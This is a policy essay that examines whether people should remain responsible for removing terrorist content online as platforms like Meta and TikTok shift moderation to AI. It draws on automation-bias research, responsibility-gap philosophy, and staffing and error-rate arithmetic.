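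Training doesn't help reviewers much when they have to guess, because it usually covers only the obvious signs of terrorist content and leaves out cultural and religious context. Some companies have detailed guidance, but it may exist only in English, even for people who moderate in other languages. FRA's interviewees said that reviewers in doubt tend to remove content. One expert said they "click this button that says 'Remove' and move on", because that is the safer choice. It is safer for the reviewer because a journalist or a regulator may find a recruitment video that stays up, whereas a wrongly removed news report will probably attract no attention, since few users appeal.

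One former insider said that after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, reviewers could not keep up and might remove items nearly automatically. The platform could still have truthfully reported those removals as human decisions.

Platforms send notices from authorities straight to specialist teams of their own employees, who have more expertise than frontline reviewers. It is strange to give these items the more expert review, because an official has already assessed them, while frontline reviewers get the items that only software has assessed. The specialists also see only a tiny part of the total, since software finds far more items than authorities report.

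Staff at large platforms gave FRA a more positive account, saying that experts with different specialisations deal with terrorist content. Both accounts may be accurate, since a company can employ specialists and still send most items to a contractor. At a small company, one person may cover terrorism along with several other jobs.

Companies rush reviewers partly by choice. If spending a minute on each item of terrorist propaganda that Facebook removed in 2022 would have taken about 520 reviewers, spending 15 seconds would have taken about 130. For a company of Meta's size, replacing a rushed look with a proper one would be a modest expense, at least for terrorist content.

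### Accepting the machine's suggestion

Even an unhurried reviewer may defer to the software, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. It can cause errors of omission, in which people overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and errors of commission, in which they follow a wrong suggestion despite evidence against it.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students flew a simulated aircraft and had to respond to events shown on their instruments. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, and the researchers told them that it could fail but the instruments would not. When the aid failed to report an event, these students responded to it 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, they followed it in about 65% of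 cases.

Professionals also follow wrong automated suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced classified 82% and 46% correctly, respectively.

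Neither experiment involved moderators, and the bias could be stronger or weaker in moderation. Moderators have less time and training than radiologists, which should make them more dependent on the software. But they may also see wrong flags all day, which gives them good reason to keep checking. A reviewer who has approved 500 correct flags in a row probably stops looking closely, so improving a classifier can make its reviewers worse at catching the mistakes that remain.

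A platform could measure the bias with the radiologists' method. It would add lawful posts, such as news reports about an attack, to the queue as though the classifier had flagged them, and count how many the reviewers left up. Human review would be a real safeguard if they left up 90%, but at 20% the platform would be paying people to approve the classifier's flags. The test would cost little, and a regulator could ask for the result.

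### Can a rule requiring oversight make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, surveyed 41 policies that require officials to oversee software that helps make public decisions. He argues that most people cannot provide the required oversight, because they struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong and often override it when it is right.

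Green's second and more troubling argument is that an oversight rule can legitimise a flawed tool without making it safe. Suppose an agency wants to use a tool that makes serious mistakes, and it responds to critics by promising that a person will review every output. The promise satisfies enough of them for the tool to go into use, but the reviewer corrects few of its mistakes. The public now has a flawed tool that it might otherwise have refused, and when something goes wrong, the blame falls on the reviewer instead of on whoever bought or built the tool.

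Blame in moderation can be similarly hard to assign. TikTok attributed the removal of Full Fact's video to a moderation error, but Full Fact still could not tell whether a person or the software had made the error.

Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that using one is appropriate at all and that the planned human oversight works in practice. He wants them to then submit this evidence to public review. He does not conclude that agencies should remove the human overseers and keep the algorithms.

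One reply is that a weak check can still be worth having. By YouTube's account, its reviewers ordinarily found no violation in millions of flagged videos each quarter, so they were not simply accepting the software's judgment. Even the least experienced radiologists resisted one wrong suggestion in five. If a platform will use a classifier anyway, having a reviewer who catches a fifth of its mistakes is better than having no reviewer.

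That reply assumes the software would be used anyway, which is the point in dispute. A welfare office can manage without an algorithm, so a rule requiring human oversight may determine whether it adopts one. A large video site can't search its uploads without software and would use it whatever the law required. Green's objection is therefore weak against software that finds posts for people to judge, but much stronger against software that decides what to remove. The platform could have people make those decisions instead, and the promise of human oversight may be what makes automated removal acceptable to legislators.

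Another reply is that companies can reduce automation bias by changing how they present the work. For example, a reviewer could judge a post before seeing the classifier's score, or have to name the rule it breaks. Companies could also mix unflagged posts into the queue, so that being in the queue is no longer evidence against a post. These measures are sensible, but they all take time, and a reviewer with a quota of 240 items an hour has only 15 seconds for each. Green's demand for evidence also still applies, because a platform would have to show that its changes worked.

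### What the work does to reviewers

Moderators of terrorist content watch people die, sometimes many times a day. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had caused post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and other conditions. In December 2024 the *Guardian* reported that a psychiatrist had diagnosed PTSD in more than 140 people who had moderated Facebook posts for a contractor in Kenya. They were suing Meta and the contractor, so they are not a representative group, and other moderators there may have been less affected.

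In their survey *Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-being* (2024), Ruth Spence and colleagues found that more than a quarter of moderators had moderate to severe psychological distress. Those who saw distressing material more often were more distressed, though the link was weaker among those with supportive colleagues. Because the survey was taken at a single point in time, it cannot prove that the material caused the distress, but the pattern is what one would expect if it did.

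Sparing reviewers distress is one of the best reasons to automate. If distress rises with exposure, it does some good each time software removes a beheading video without a reviewer having to watch it. Meta (2026) lists "repetitive reviews of graphic content" among the tasks better suited to technology, and the Oversight Board's *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* also expresses the hope of sparing reviewers. The case is stronger for the most graphic videos, which are often already known and need little judgement, so automating their removal loses little accuracy. It is weaker for a post praising a dead fighter, which needs far more judgement and is usually much less painful to read.

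The harm also comes partly from how companies organise the work. FRA's civil society and academic experts said that conditions had improved somewhat for platforms' own employees, but that contractors' staff still had low wages, little support and heavy exposure to disturbing material. They also said that poor conditions make wrongful removals more likely. A company could respond by giving reviewers shorter shifts and proper care, by replacing them with automation, or by automating review of the worst material and treating the remaining reviewers better.

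### Meta moves towards AI first

On 19 March 2026 Meta announced that it would use more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules and rely less on outside contractors. According to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026), the new tools use large language models, and the contractors include Accenture. Meta said the change would take several years.

In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promises to move to "AI-first enforcement" only when the technology has consistently done better than its existing systems "in all of our tests". Meta compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before the model makes real decisions, and keeps monitoring it afterwards. People will continue to write the rules, evaluate the models, make the final decision when someone appeals against losing an account, and handle reports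 to the police.

This condition is serious, but it only requires a new model to do better than Meta's existing systems. If those systems still got 77% of their Arabic terrorism removals wrong, as they did according to documents leaked in 2021, a model that was wrong 70% of the time would pass. The guarantee of a human decision on appeal covers disabled accounts, but there is no equivalent promise for a single post. In the EU, the Digital Services Act's rule on complaints partly fills that gap.

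Meta said that in early results its new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. User reports of accounts impersonating the most targeted celebrities fell by over 80%. The systems also work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas coverage was previously limited to about 80 languages. None of the published results concerns terrorist content, although Meta names terrorism first among the severe violations it concentrates on. A post is a scam regardless of who posts it, so success with scams is little evidence that the systems can tell propaganda from reporting, which can depend on who posts the material.

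According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarises a *Financial Times* report, language models had already taken over half of all requests for human review. They were due to handle about nine in ten by the end of 2026 for some types of content, which the article does not name. Insiders attributed the speed of the change to the billions of dollars that Meta would save and could spend on AI. Meta denied this.

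The job cuts are easy to exaggerate because several things happened at once. Paul (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI*, reported for Reuters that Meta laid off 10% of its employees on 20 May, after considering plans to shrink some teams by as much as 60%. It cancelled a second round of layoffs planned for November. Those plans covered the whole company, and Meta would not say which units had faced the deepest cuts.

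The contractors' job losses are more closely connected to moderation. In April, Covalen, which works for Meta in Dublin, put about 700 jobs at risk, on top of earlier redundancies. *Covalen, Internal restructuring in Ireland* (2026), a factsheet from the EU agency Eurofound, links this to Meta's decision to use fewer outside moderators. But The Journal, an Irish news site, reports that over 500 of the jobs were in AI annotation, or labelling material for AI systems. So at most about 200 of the people affected can have been moderators, managers or quality checkers.

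### What the employees say

On 25 November 2026 the *Guardian* published interviews with Meta employees who thought the change was going badly. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts that one called it "really a mess" and described trying to contact certain teams and finding that they no longer existed. The employees spoke of "skeleton teams". Some teams had lost half their staff, and Infobae, an Argentine news site, reports that others were down to a third of their former size.

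They mainly complained that the AI systems misread context, particularly in languages other than English, and remove posts that should stay. Each mistake also affects more users because software works so much faster than people. Mistakes had become harder to get corrected, even for users who knew someone at the company. Insiders quoted earlier by the *Financial Times* had similar worries. One thought there was too little oversight for such a rapid change, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, and others said Meta lacked adequate measures of the models' performance. Meta rejected the criticism.

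These employees were anonymous, and people who fear for their jobs have reasons to think badly of the replacement. They also see mistakes one at a time, so they may not know whether mistakes have become more common overall. But they are well placed to know whether a team still exists and whether anyone answers an appeal, so their account deserves considerable weight on those points.

Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 657 incidents in 44 countries in the first half of 2026. Of these, 514 were on Meta's platforms, compared with 210 in all of 2025. The increase fits the employees' account, but it could also mean that more people had heard of the group and reported to it. Infobae rightly warns that the list does not prove that each decision was wrong or that AI caused it. The figures on appeals are more worrying. Users said they had appealed in 296 cases, but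 the group could document a reply in only 98, and it was not known whether a person had written any of those replies.

### What "13% fewer mistakes" leaves out

Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average when enforcing its rules, and found 10% more real violations. This is believable, because a good language model can read a caption, a profile and a thread of replies in less time than a contractor takes to read the caption, and it doesn't get tired. A 13% advantage seems rather small if the people in the comparison had 15 seconds and an English rulebook.

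Infobae points out that Meta has not explained how it ran the tests, what it counted as a mistake or which languages it included. The figures also don't show how often either side is wrong. If people were wrong about 10% of the posts they removed, 13% fewer mistakes would lower that rate to 8.7%. If they were wrong about 50%, the rate would still be 43.5%.

An average improvement can also hide a group for whom things got worse. Suppose reviewers make 100 mistakes in a batch of posts, 90 on posts in English and 10 on posts in Arabic. On the same batch, the software makes 72 mistakes in English and 15 in Arabic. The total falls by 13%, to 87, but mistakes on Arabic posts rise by 50%. The employees' complaint about other languages and Meta's figure could therefore both be true. Publishing the results by language and by rule would settle the question, and Meta must already have most of the numbers.

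The test results depend heavily on who decided what counted as a mistake. According to heise online, Meta trained the models partly on human reviewers' past decisions in appeals. If similar reviewers also supplied the correct answers for the test, a model that misunderstood Palestinian Arabic in the same way as the reviewers would be marked correct. Appeal decisions are probably better than first decisions, because the reviewer knows that someone has objected. But people make these decisions, so a company with fewer people hearing appeals will have fewer new decisions for training and testing its models.

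The comparison also reveals little about the kinds of mistake each makes. Contractors misread posts in different ways, so one may remove a news report that another would have left up, while a model repeats the same mistake on every similar post until somebody notices. Meta says that it monitors its models continuously and can adjust them quickly, which is an advantage over retraining thousands of contractors. However, the employees thought the company no longer had enough people to notice such mistakes.

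### TikTok's cuts

TikTok has also moved towards automated moderation. The company says that automated systems made 97% of its removals between January and April 2026, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber (*TikTok yüzlerce çalışanı yapay zeka ile içerik denetimi kapsamında işten çıkarıyor*). More than 400 people left its London office in 2025. In July 2026 it cut trust and safety jobs for the second year running, including about 300 in Dublin (The Straits Times, *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year*, 2026). Full Fact reports that TikTok has also closed entire moderation teams in Berlin and the Netherlands. Some of the dismissed moderators are opposing the cuts (Elton, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, 2026).

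AI does not explain all of these cuts. TikTok did not attribute the Dublin cuts to it, and Israel (2026) reports in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* that the platforms are also moving some of the work elsewhere. A reviewer in another country may serve a user whose post is removed just as well, provided that the reviewer knows the language and has more than a few seconds to decide.

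Both companies still have a legal duty to keep people involved. In November and December 2024 the Irish authority found that TikTok, X, Facebook and Instagram were exposed to terrorist content, after TikTok had received 191 removal orders and Facebook 33. The 2021 EU regulation therefore requires human oversight of any technical measures they take in response. The regulation sets no minimum number of reviewers, so the cuts alone do not breach it. But the Irish authority must assess each company's measures, and it could ask how often the remaining reviewers overrule the software and how often they should have overruled it.

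## Should a person remain responsible for each removal?

A company that dismissed all its reviewers would still be responsible, in some sense, for whatever its software removed. The word can mean three things here, and people who argue about human moderation often have different ones in mind:

- making the decision, which means judging a post and choosing whether it stays up;
- answering for the decision, which means explaining it to the person affected, hearing objections and putting mistakes right;
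- being liable for the decision, which means bearing consequences such as a fine or an order to pay compensation.

People and companies often have to answer and pay for things they did not decide. If a delivery driver hits a parked car while working, the car's owner can claim from the driver's employer, even if the employer had no part in the accident. Moderation already separates deciding, answering and paying in the same way. When a contractor's reviewer removes a news report, the reviewer decides, but the channel complains to the platform, and a regulator would fine the platform. The reviewer may never learn of the complaint. With a removal order, an official decides and gives the reasons, while the platform risks a fine if it acts too slowly.

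A platform could answer for every automated removal, and accept liability for it, without anyone having judged the post. But under the definition of accountability that Yeung (2019) uses in *Responsibility and AI*, a study for the Council of Europe, someone must explain and justify a decision against some standard, and then make amends for any fault. Whoever does this must be able to see the post, find out why it was removed and restore it. TikTok made amends when it restored Full Fact's video, but it gave almost no explanation beyond blaming a moderation error.

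### Does every removal need a human decision?

The argument that a person must decide runs roughly as follows:

1. Removing a post restricts someone's right to free expression.
2. Nobody should restrict a right without judging the case in its context and having reasons for the restriction.
3. Software cannot judge context or have reasons.
4. Therefore a person must decide on each removal.

Removing a post nearly always restricts expression, but the restriction can be trivial or severe. Human rights law primarily binds states, so it applies directly when a state orders a removal. If the owner of a gardening forum deletes a political rant, the author can post it elsewhere and has little to complain about. A platform with billions of users is more like a state than like that forum, at least for an archive that would lose ten years of footage and most of its audience. The premise is sound for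 the removals that matter most, but it doesn't justify treating a lost comment like a lost account.

People can also fairly ask for judgement and reasons, but one judgement can cover many posts. An anonymous account that reposts a known recruitment film without comment adds nothing new to judge, whereas a news channel that shows the film does add something. People can reasonably demand that someone has judged every feature of a post that bears on whether it should come down. A database match alone doesn't meet that standard, but meeting it doesn't require a fresh review of every post.

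A person does not always have to judge content before a platform removes it. A smoke detector can empty a theatre before anyone has decided that there is a fire. People accept this because waiting could be deadly, the interruption is short and somebody then checks. A platform could defend hiding a suspected livestream of an attack on the same grounds, but not deleting a two-year-old documentary, since nothing about the documentary is urgent.

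Some people would answer that anyone accused of spreading terrorist propaganda deserves another human being's attention, regardless of accuracy and timing. This argument is persuasive when a platform closes someone's account, and more so if the platform also reports them to the police. It is much less persuasive if a moderator with a quota spends only 15 seconds on the case.

In 2018, the Council of Europe's experts claimed that software cannot judge context. That is harder to defend now that language models can read a caption and the replies. How reliably they tell news reports from terrorist content has not yet been measured, but the same question about error rates applies to people. In a case that Meta's Oversight Board decided in 2024, software had flagged a news outlet's video of a speech in Pakistan's parliament 45 times as possible incitement. One reviewer thought the video broke the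 rules, another thought it did not, and Meta's experts had to decide.

Reasons are harder to assess, since a model can write a fluent explanation that had no influence on its answer. People do this too, but a model's reasons are easy to test. If the stated reason for removing a video is that the post contained no commentary, the platform can add commentary, run the post again and see whether the answer changes. It can repeat this with thousands of posts overnight, and if the answer rarely changes, the stated reason is wrong and the platform should not send it to users. The same test would hardly work on a reviewer, who would have to be paid for every repetition and might remember the post.

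A model cannot be held responsible for a removal, however well it interprets context, because it has nothing to lose, cannot compensate anyone and has no authority to change the policy it applies. This is a good reason to hold a person or a company responsible for what the model does, but it does not show that a person must make each decision.

The argument also assumes that a person can supply what the software lacks. A reviewer who does not know the dialect cannot, nor can one whose instructions require removing a complaint about a road named after a "shaheed". So the argument works for posts whose context matters, as long as a capable reviewer is available and software has not proved as good as that reviewer. Today those posts probably include the war crimes archive's video and the ironic meme about an attack. The number may fall as the models improve.

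### Blaming nobody, or blaming the reviewer

If software makes the decision, there may be nobody to blame for a mistake. Matthias (2004) named this problem in *The responsibility gap*. He starts from the principle that we can fairly hold people responsible only for what they control, meaning that they know the relevant facts and can choose between courses of action. An ordinary machine's manual describes what it will do, so the operator is responsible when the machine does that, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does something else. A machine that learns can change its own rules while in use, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict its behaviour. In Matthias's view, nobody then has enough control to deserve the blame.

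One of Matthias's examples resembles moderation. A system diagnoses lung cancer from images of cells in places that have no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer by accepting more false alarms, and it wrongly tells a healthy patient that she is ill. An expert could verify every diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but Matthias thinks this defeats the purpose, because nobody would need the machine if an expert were always available.

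That objection does not apply to platforms. A classifier that picks a thousand suspicious videos out of ten million is very useful even if a person then has to watch all thousand. The platform also has more control than the designers Matthias describes. An engineer cannot predict that the classifier will remove the archive's video, but she can estimate how many lawful videos it will remove in a week, and someone at the company chose the threshold that produces that number. The company can also restore a wrongly removed video if it has kept a copy, whereas nobody can recover the rover in another of Matthias's examples, which steers itself into a hole on Mars.

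In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a woman pushing a bicycle after mistaking her for another vehicle. Yeung argues that its developers probably could not have foreseen that exact mistake, but could have foreseen that the car would misread unusual shapes and that someone might die as a result. The law of negligence makes people liable for harm they should reasonably have foreseen, so the outcome of a case can depend on how broadly a court describes the harm. Since YouTube's removals of Syrian war videos, no large platform could plausibly call it unforeseeable that a classifier would remove war footage by mistake.

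Yeung points out that legal responsibility for human rights violations does not normally depend on fault. Her example is Facebook's 2016 removal of the famous photograph of a naked nine-year-old girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. Where national law obliges companies to respect human rights, Facebook would be responsible for violating freedom of expression even if software had removed the picture on its own and no designer had foreseen the removal. A company may therefore owe a user a remedy even when nobody is to blame.

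Strict responsibility of this kind is a good answer to the claim that automation leaves no one responsible, but it would not achieve much alone. It works only if national law binds companies, which it may not. The user must still show that the removal was a violation and not a justified restriction. Because losing a post rarely causes harm that a court can value in money, compensation may be too small to change a company's behaviour, particularly compared with the EU's fines for removing material too slowly.

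Yeung also distinguishes duties about the future from responsibility for what has already happened. Meta's promise to test its models before relying on them is the first kind. Meta could keep that promise fully and still have nobody to deal with a user whose post the model removed.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, divide Matthias's gap into four, and add that such gaps can arise with software that learns nothing. For a mistaken removal, the four would look something like this:

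- Culpability: nobody deserves blame for the mistake.
- Moral accountability: nobody involved can explain to the user why it happened.
- Public accountability: regulators and citizens cannot find out how the system makes such decisions.
- Active responsibility: nobody regards it as their job to prevent the next mistake.

If a person has to approve each removal, there will usually be someone to blame, but having someone to blame is probably the least useful of the four to the user. A person caused the #AlAqsa mistake, with no learning software involved, but Meta had no one whose job was to prevent it.

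Making reviewers take the blame can also protect a bad system. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2016) studied accidents involving highly automated systems and the media coverage of them. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a moral crumple zone, a person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", as EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, puts it. Yeung retells one of Elish's cases, the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot switched off as designed, and the startled pilots made a series of errors. News coverage concentrated on those errors and paid little attention to automation's part in them.

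A moderator with 15 seconds to check a classifier's decision is in a similar position. If she approves a wrongful removal, the company can call it human error, retrain her or end her contract, and leave the classifier's threshold unchanged. The comparison is imperfect because a moderator's mistakes do not lead to public inquiries and users hardly ever learn who made them. Still, she risks blame if she overrules the classifier, and fear of that blame can affect her decisions. Yeung quotes a similar warning about air traffic controllers who supervise automated systems, who take on a heavy moral responsibility if they intervene and so may feel safer leaving the system alone.

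### From states to companies to machines

Governments are also involved in the shift to automation. The extract that VOX-Pol published includes the objection that states use companies to restrict speech they could not lawfully restrict themselves. Automation extends this objection, because states pass censorship to companies, which then pass it to machines. A state has to act under a law, in proportion to its aim and subject to the courts, but most of these limits are much weaker for a company enforcing its own rules. When the company automates the decision, journalists and courts also no longer have a moderator to question about it. British Prime Minister Theresa May in effect asked for both changes in January 2018, when she called on technology companies to remove terrorist content faster and said that it should ultimately be "removed automatically", according to *Regulating terrorist content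 on social media* (Macdonald, Correia and Watkin, 2019).

How far the objection applies depends on why the platform removed the post. It applies fully when the platform acted because an official referred the post and an order might follow. But platforms would remove much of this material even if no government had ever asked, because advertisers do not want to appear beside beheadings and most users do not want to see them.

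The objection also gives less support to human moderators than it seems to. Neither a contractor's employee with a rulebook nor a classifier is a court, so hiring more moderators does not restore the legal limits that applied to the state. It would make more sense to require the state to answer for what it asks companies to remove. Some people would go further and require a court order for every removal. *The Use of AI in Online Content Moderation*, from the American think tank AEI, attributes this position to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, India's Supreme Court and certain Latin American legislatures, and notes that it protects speech because trials are slow and expensive.

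Courts could not examine everything that platforms remove, but officials could take much more responsibility for the items they flag. EU authorities have averaged only about 160 referrals a day across 27 countries. At that volume, an official could write down the reasons for each referral and have the platform pass them on to the user, unless doing so would compromise an investigation. A judge could then review a sample of the referrals.

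Macdonald, Correia and Watkin would apply the same principles directly to companies. They argue that automated blocking is a form of regulation because it steers what people can do, and that it should therefore respect the rule of law even when a private company does it. Their requirements for companies include defining terrorist content clearly and offering adequate appeals. They draw on the legal scholar Roger Brownsword's distinction between a rule, which tells people they ought not to do something, and a technical barrier, which makes it impossible. Someone who thinks a rule is mistaken can break it openly and defend herself afterwards. An upload filter prevents this, and because nobody else sees the post, it is hard for others to take her side.

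### Judging the system by its errors

In *Governing Online Speech* (2021), the legal scholar Evelyn Douek argues for judging moderation by its pattern of errors rather than post by post. American lawyers in particular, Douek argues, tend to think of free speech as a matter of one speaker and one right, an approach Douek calls "posts-as-trumps". That approach cannot work for companies that make millions of decisions, because even moderators with unlimited time would make a very large number of mistakes. The questions are therefore how many errors are reasonable and which kind a society would rather have.

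Douek gives the example of Facebook's 2020 ban on advertisements for medical masks, which was meant to stop people from exploiting the pandemic. The software blocked volunteers who were sewing masks for hospital staff, while scammers' advertisements still got through. A stricter setting would have blocked more volunteers, and a looser one would have let through more scammers.

A simple formula makes this kind of choice explicit. Let p be the probability that a post is terrorist content, W the harm of removing the post if it is lawful, and L the harm of leaving it up if it is terrorist content. Removing it does less harm on average when:

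p > W ÷ (W + L)

If leaving up a live attack would be 99 times as bad as interrupting an innocent broadcast, the platform should interrupt a broadcast once the probability that it shows an attack reaches 1%. If the two harms are equal, as they might be for an ambiguous slogan, the platform should remove the post only if it is more than 50% likely to be terrorist content. If wrongly removing the slogan would be four times as bad as wrongly leaving it up, the threshold rises to 80%.

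Whoever sets a classifier's threshold is in effect choosing these weights, and a law that required a person to approve each removal could leave that more important decision unexamined. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, Douek (2022) urges lawmakers to examine the decisions that companies make before any individual case arises. Ari Waldman, reviewing the paper in Jotwell, explains that a moderator who restores a post does not change the training or design that led to its removal. Under Douek's proposals, as Waldman describes them, companies would employ people to argue for fair moderation, shield them from departments with other priorities, disclose data and undergo audits. Waldman likes the approach but warns that companies could fill in compliance forms and change little.

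Klonick (2023), in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, replies that scholars had been describing moderation as a system for years, and that individual decisions are an essential part of that system. She fears that presenting a focus on systems and a focus on individual decisions as alternatives could undo the transparency and procedural protections that campaigners worked hard to win. She also objects to Douek's enforcement plan, which would have a new government agency oversee the least visible parts of moderation.

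The cartoon of Colombian police gives some support to both of them. As Douek might have predicted, Meta left it in the image bank even though nearly every appeal succeeded. But those appeals were the best evidence that something was wrong with the bank, and Meta would not have had it if users had been unable to appeal.

As with Meta's 13%, a good overall figure can hide a terrible one for a particular group. The Dangerous Speech Project's *Content moderation needs auditing at scale starting with Israel and Palestine* compares this to American drug laws, which are neutral on paper but have been used by the authorities to imprison Black Americans far more often than white Americans. An auditor would therefore have to measure mistakes separately for each group.

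Even if a system is right 99 times out of 100, the person whose post it wrongly removes deserves an explanation and should have the post restored. Douek accepts at least part of this, and thinks a platform owes stronger procedures to someone whose account it closes than to someone whose post it labels. The disagreement is therefore smaller than it looks. A company should rely on error rates to decide whether to use a tool and where to set its threshold, and it should review individual cases to correct the tool's mistakes.

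### How many reviewers would it take?

Imagine that a large platform's software flags a million posts a day as possible terrorist content. That is about twice as many as Facebook would have had to check in 2022 if one flag in three had been right. If each reviewer spends six hours a day looking at posts, the number of reviewers depends on how long each post gets:

| Time per post | Hours of review a day | Reviewers on duty |
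|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 4,167 | About 700 |
| One minute | 16,667 | About 2,800 |
| Five minutes | 83,333 | About 13,900 |

Reviewers also need days off. If they work five days in seven, the platform has to employ about 970 people to spend 15 seconds on each flag, or about 19,400 to spend five minutes. Facebook reportedly had about 15,000 moderators in total, covering all kinds of content, which is fewer than the five-minute reviews would require.

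A reviewer with five minutes can watch a short video, read the caption and look at the account, but probably cannot verify that a self-described archive is genuine. With 15 seconds, she can do little more than recognise a logo. Companies could afford a requirement that a person approve every removal if 15-second reviews satisfied it, and they would have a strong incentive to keep reviews that short. A legislator who wanted reviewers to make real decisions would have to set a standard for the quality of each review as well as require one.

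But a platform does not have to spend the same time on every post. If 900,000 of the million flags match items that a person has already judged, and the software removes those automatically, about 1,400 reviewers on duty can give the remaining 100,000 posts five minutes each. The platform should also send a match to a reviewer if the new post adds something that might change its meaning, such as a commentary or a newsroom's account. If one match in ten needs this review, the total rises to about 2,600 reviewers, still less than a fifth of the number needed to give every post five minutes. The proportions are invented, but they show that a platform can save far more labour by choosing carefully which posts people review than by rushing the reviews.

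Small platforms have fewer flags to review but may lack the staff to review them. A file-sharing site with 300 flags a day would need 25 hours of daily review at five minutes per flag, or about four people. It may not have four employees, and those it has may not speak Arabic.

### Four ways to divide the work

Platforms can use people more sparingly in several ways. Four of the main ones are:

- Automatic removal of known copies only: software deletes items that match one a person has already judged, and a person decides on everything else before it comes down.
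- Temporary hiding: software hides whatever it flags, and a person then restores or removes it by a deadline.
- Sampling audits: software removes posts by itself, and people re-examine a random sample to find out what it gets wrong.
- Human appeal: software removes posts by itself, and a person reviews a removal if the user objects.

The table shows how each would deal with four posts: a livestreamed attack, a re-uploaded propaganda film, a news report that includes footage from the film, and a political slogan in an Arabic dialect that a stranger might take for a threat.

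| | Livestreamed attack | Re-uploaded film | News report | Slogan in dialect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known copies only | Misses the broadcast but blocks later copies | Works well | Removes the report if the footage matches | Stays up until a person decides |
| Temporary hiding | Quick, if the software notices the attack | Works, but wastes reviewers' time | Comes back, perhaps too late | Comes back if the reviewer understands it |
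| Sampling audits | No help on the day | Confirm that matching works | Reveal a pattern but restore few reports | Reveal a pattern if auditors know the dialect |
| Human appeal | Too slow to matter | Rarely needed | Helps newsrooms that complain | Helps if the user appeals and the reviewer understands |

Some combinations of these methods are better than any single one. Audits are a poor substitute for appeals because a user whose removed post is not in the audit sample has nobody to ask about it.

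Livestreamed attacks are the strongest case for temporary hiding. The video is new, so it matches nothing on a list of known material, and a few minutes' delay can allow others to copy it. A platform could hide a suspicious broadcast even when the estimated probability of an attack is low, and have a reviewer on call to look at it at once. The review needs to be fast because if the broadcast was of a protest, the audience will have missed it, even if the platform restores the recording an hour later. Once a reviewer has confirmed an attack, software can block the copies. None of this helps if nothing flags the broadcast, as in Christchurch, where Facebook first heard of the video after it had ended.

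For the re-uploaded film, few methods would work better than automatic removal, which also spares reviewers from checking each copy. YouTube took a similar approach in 2017 to the jihadist preacher Anwar al-Awlaki. It banned all his material, including videos that broke none of its other rules, and used digital fingerprints to flag the videos before anyone saw them. Macdonald, Correia and Watkin report that a search for his name returned more than 70,000 videos before the ban and fewer than 20,000 afterwards. The later results were overwhelmingly news reports, debates about the legality of his killing and scholars' refutations of his work. So a platform can remove a great deal of propaganda by matching and still leave plenty of discussion of it online. The search results cannot show how many news reports were removed along with the lectures.

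Automatic matching does the most harm to news reports, since they may contain the same footage as terrorist propaganda. Sending matches from newsrooms and archives to a reviewer would prevent many of these mistakes. A platform that hides posts temporarily also needs a rule for those that nobody reviews before the deadline. Keeping them hidden would in effect remove them without review, but restoring them automatically could let propagandists flood the queue and wait for their own videos to reappear. A sensible compromise would be to restore unreviewed posts by default, except those that contain footage of an attack and come from accounts with no sign of a journalistic or research purpose. This would still keep attack footage hidden when it was posted by an archive that had just opened an account.

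Audits are a cheap way to find out how often such mistakes happen. If about 5% of removals are wrong and a platform wants to measure this to within one percentage point, with the usual 95% confidence, it needs a random sample of about:

1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 1,800 removals

The number of removals that auditors need to check hardly depends on whether the platform removed a hundred thousand posts or a hundred million. Checking 1,800 removals at five minutes each takes 150 hours. But if the software removed a million posts and 5% of those removals were mistakes, it wrongly removed 50,000 posts, and the auditors will have found only about 90 of them. To reverse the other mistakes, the platform would have to correct the tool, run it again over everything it had removed and restore what it no longer flags.

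The slogan is the hardest of the four. It is rarely urgent, so it can usually stay up until a person has decided, unless someone has put the phrase on a blocklist. An audit of the whole platform would include hardly any posts in the dialect, so auditors would need a separate sample of about 1,800 dialect posts. Appeals miss most cases because few users make them. All four methods depend on the same scarce people. If the reviewer, the auditor and the person who hears the appeal all learned their Arabic in another country, they may all misread the slogan as a threat, and the company's records would not show the error even though three people had examined the post.
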